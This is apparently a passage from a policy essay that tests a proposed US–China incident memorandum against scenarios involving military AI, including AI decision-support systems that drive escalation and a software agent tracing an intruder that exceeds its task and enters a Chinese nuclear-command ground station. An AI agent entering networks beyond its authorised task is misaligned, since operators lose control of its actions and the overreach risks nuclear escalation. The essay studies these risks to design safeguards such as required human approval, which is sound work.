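Suppose China starts a large exercise near Taiwan. The US Air Force disperses its bombers from Guam so that a single strike cannot destroy them all. A Chinese decision-support system, trained on past wars in which air forces dispersed before attacking, raises its estimate of the chance of an American attack and recommends sending mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons. A US system detects the launchers on the road, raises its estimate of the chance of a Chinese attack and recommends deploying a second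 aircraft carrier. A commander reads each recommendation, finds it sensible and approves it. By the fifth day, both governments expect an attack that neither has planned.

Both systems have the facts right, and countries often do take these steps before a war, but each system mistakes the other side's reaction for a plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond could together cause this kind of escalation without any AI deciding to start a conflict. Xiao Qian, who also replied to Sisson, sees a "security dilemma" in the US–Chinese rivalry over AI. The political scientist John Herz used that term in 1950 for situations in which states make others less secure by trying to protect themselves.

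#### Why the memorandum fails

The agreement's trigger condition is not met, because commanders intended and authorised every move. Each side regards its own moves as defensive, so neither knows that it has anything to explain. They have days to talk, more than in most crises, but no event to discuss. If an American officer did write that the bombers had moved only as a precaution, an attacker could write the same. If nobody wrote, neither side would notice, because no message was due.

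Armed forces faced this problem before modern AI. In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence told its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming nuclear attack, and ran a computer model to judge whether the United States was gaining a decisive lead. In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Germany, saw signs of this and advised against raising the American alert in response. The exercise ended without incident, and historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

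AI could leave fewer people in a position to do what Perroots did. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. Targeting is a different job from judging a rival's intentions, but similar staff cuts among those who judge intentions would remove many of the people who might object.

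AI could also speed up the exchange. Suppose each side answers every precaution it sees with one that is 10 per cent larger. After ten answers, the latest precaution is 2.6 times the size of the first. This takes ten days if staffs review the situation once a day, but it could take ten hours if commanders act on estimates that software updates every hour.

By the same arithmetic, if better information halved each side's reactions, each move would be only 55 per cent as large as the one before it, and the exchange would die out. The same would happen if only one side's reactions were halved, because each round trip would then shrink the precautions by about 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that communication can end the exchange by weakening reactions enough, even if the two sides still don't trust each other.

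#### What could be added

Advance notice is the most familiar remedy. The United States and China already have a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, and Kahl would add peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, followed by an exchange of safety lessons. A notice of a raised alert could give the type of forces, their maximum number and an end date. Commanders would object that dispersal protects bombers only if the enemy cannot find them, so the notice should leave out locations. A more serious objection is that exercises are a well-known cover for attacks. The end date offers some protection because the rival can see whether the forces have gone home by then.

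Agreed questions would let the frightened side speak first. This idea was severely tested in 2022 under the Vienna Document, which sets a 48-hour deadline for answers. On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia about the forces near its border. Russia had to specify the areas, the end date, the units and their numbers, and the types of weapons, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reports that Russia's formal reply on 14 February denied any activity that required notice. Representatives of 44 states met on 16 February to discuss this, but Russia missed both that meeting and the next one on 18 February, according to the Ukrainian statement in the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine six days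 after the second meeting.

The procedure did not prevent the war, but Russia had already massed its forces for one. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI concludes that such arrangements cannot stop a state that seeks war and can at best give early warning, which the Vienna Document did in 2022. When neither side wants a war, both have a reason to answer properly. A secretive government may still refuse to answer even though it has nothing to hide, and so look guilty. Regular questions in calm years would make this less likely, because both sides would learn what a normal answer looks like and a refusal would stand out.

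In talks on doctrine, each side could explain which precautions it takes routinely. Analysts could then adjust their software to give less weight to bombers leaving Guam during a Chinese exercise. But a government could lie about its doctrine, and an accurate description would help an enemy make plans. Sun's proposal for joint crisis simulations avoids much of this problem. Officers could play both sides with invented forces and software, and watch the precautions build up without revealing a real plan.

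General Milley's call in 2020 shows that reassurance can work when no weapon has gone astray, but it depended on Washington learning that the Chinese military was afraid. The memorandum does not cover this case, so reassurance would again depend on chance. One more clause could let a party ask about preparations it cannot explain and require the other to reply within 12 hours with the type of forces, their maximum number and an end date. That could slow this kind of escalation between two governments that both want to avoid war.

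Each military could do more through its own rules. It could let software report the rival's actions but not recommend an alert level, and require a full day between increases in readiness unless an attack was under way. Commanders would object that a rival preparing a real attack would gain a day. They would also have no way to check whether the rival followed the same rules. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors could tell two outwardly identical missiles apart by measuring neutrons, and that AI has no comparable test. But a government that slows only its own reactions still lowers the risk of being rushed into a war, so it could adopt these rules without a promise from its rival.

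### A software agent enters a network that serves nuclear command

A US military software agent tracing an intruder follows the trail into a Chinese satellite ground station that carries messages for both conventional and nuclear forces. Chinese defenders find the agent six days later, during a dispute over Taiwan.

The trigger covers the intrusion, but the operators may not have noticed it. China knows first, so the exchange again begins with a question. The 1976 protocol also had a code for this, "ATOM 333," which reported interference with missile warning systems or their communications and asked for clarification. Chinese leaders could wait days for an answer in a calm month. According to the experts quoted by AsiaOne, they might have only minutes in a crisis to judge whether an attack had begun.

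A duty officer in Hawaii could only reply that the Americans were checking. Someone with access to secret cyber operations could explain that the agent had exceeded its task and that its operators had shut it down. This fuller answer would include a list of the computers the agent had reached and the passwords it had used. Beijing has good reason to doubt any claim of accident, since intelligence services break into such networks on purpose. The list would be the most convincing part, because Chinese engineers could check it and close the gaps. For the same reason, an intelligence agency that valued the access would try to stop the duty office from sending the list.

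If no answer came, China might disconnect the ground station to be safe. Its leaders would then lose part of their contact with their own forces just when they feared an attack.

Several experts would forbid such intrusions in advance. Kahl proposes a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command, and Tianjiao Jiang wants a red line against autonomous attacks on it. But a pledge against interference might not cover an agent that only copied files. Operators would also need to know which networks to avoid, and neither government would publish a list that an enemy could use for targeting. A broader rule that no agent may enter any foreign military network without a person's approval would be easier to follow.

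Separating nuclear from conventional networks would make an intrusion less frightening, because the defenders would know that the intruder could not reach the nuclear network. Sun doubts that this is practical. Many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both purposes, and he thinks separating them could even be counterproductive. An attacker might also know exactly what to strike if the nuclear network were separate. The US military, meanwhile, plans to connect nuclear command more closely to its other networks.

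Sun's objection is strongest for satellites and weapons, which are very expensive to duplicate. It is weaker for the computers that check and forward launch orders, which a military could isolate at much lower cost and without its rival's agreement.

### The system belongs to an ally or a company

A Philippine navy drone running American software rams a Chinese ship. The sample clause covers only systems that a party operates, so Washington has no duty to report the collision and may first hear of it when Beijing asks. The American duty officer can truthfully answer that the drone is not American and that Washington is asking Manila about it. That may not satisfy Beijing, because an American company supplied the software and the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines.

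*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that autonomous systems in proxy conflicts could hit a great power's forces by mistake. It also says deniability might slow escalation, because a patron can disown what its partner did. That helps only if the rival accepts the denial. If nobody answers, China may retaliate against the Philippines, and the United States would have to decide whether its treaty applied.

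When two countries run a military operation together, each government can easily leave the other to explain it. In February 2022 the Baltic states asked Belarus about a joint exercise with Russia. Belarus replied that the exercise was too small to fall under the reporting rules, according to Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022). Belarus attended a meeting about the exercise but denied that attending meant accepting the procedure, according to its foreign ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022). Ukraine had to ask Russia separately about the Russian troops in Belarus.

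Consulting allies can also slow a reply. After the 1979 false alarm, Washington briefed its NATO partners while it was still considering how to answer Brezhnev, as the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) records.

A company's engineers may learn of a problem with its system long before any official does. If an American company's model entered a Chinese port's computers during a test, the company would have to tell its own government before that government could tell Beijing. Mishra and colleagues note that smaller states can now license commercial models for military use, so a single faulty update could affect several armed forces at once. They also note that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with the security services on request. Washington might therefore not believe a Chinese official who said a company had acted alone.

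A drafter could extend the duty to events caused by a party's companies or by systems it supplied to allies. The duty would start when the government learns of the event. Domestic law would have to require companies to report to the duty office within hours. Officials may resist because reporting a company's accident can seem like accepting blame, and company lawyers may advise waiting. The rule that a report admits no fault would partly ease both worries.

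A multilateral line would let Manila explain itself directly. But more members would mean more leaks and more arguments over who may join. Beijing would also almost certainly refuse a line that included Taiwan, where such an incident is especially likely. Separate links between China and each US ally, all using the same message codes, would be easier to set up, but Washington would still have to explain incidents involving Taiwan's drones to Beijing, even though it did not control the drones.

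### Verdicts

| Case | Does the trigger fire? | What the memorandum achieves | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed boat fires | Yes | Good chance of preventing retaliation | Human approval before firing |
| False launch warning | Only if forces go on alert | Little during the alarm, more afterwards | Longer decision times |
| Precautions on both sides | No | Nothing as drafted; some help with notices and agreed questions | Limits on AI advice about alerts, and slower increases in readiness |
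| Agent in a nuclear network | Yes, but often days late | A way to ask, with a doubtful answer | Human approval for intrusions, and isolated launch-order computers |
| Ally's or company's system | No, unless the text covers it | A relay that may be slow | Company reporting laws and links with allies |
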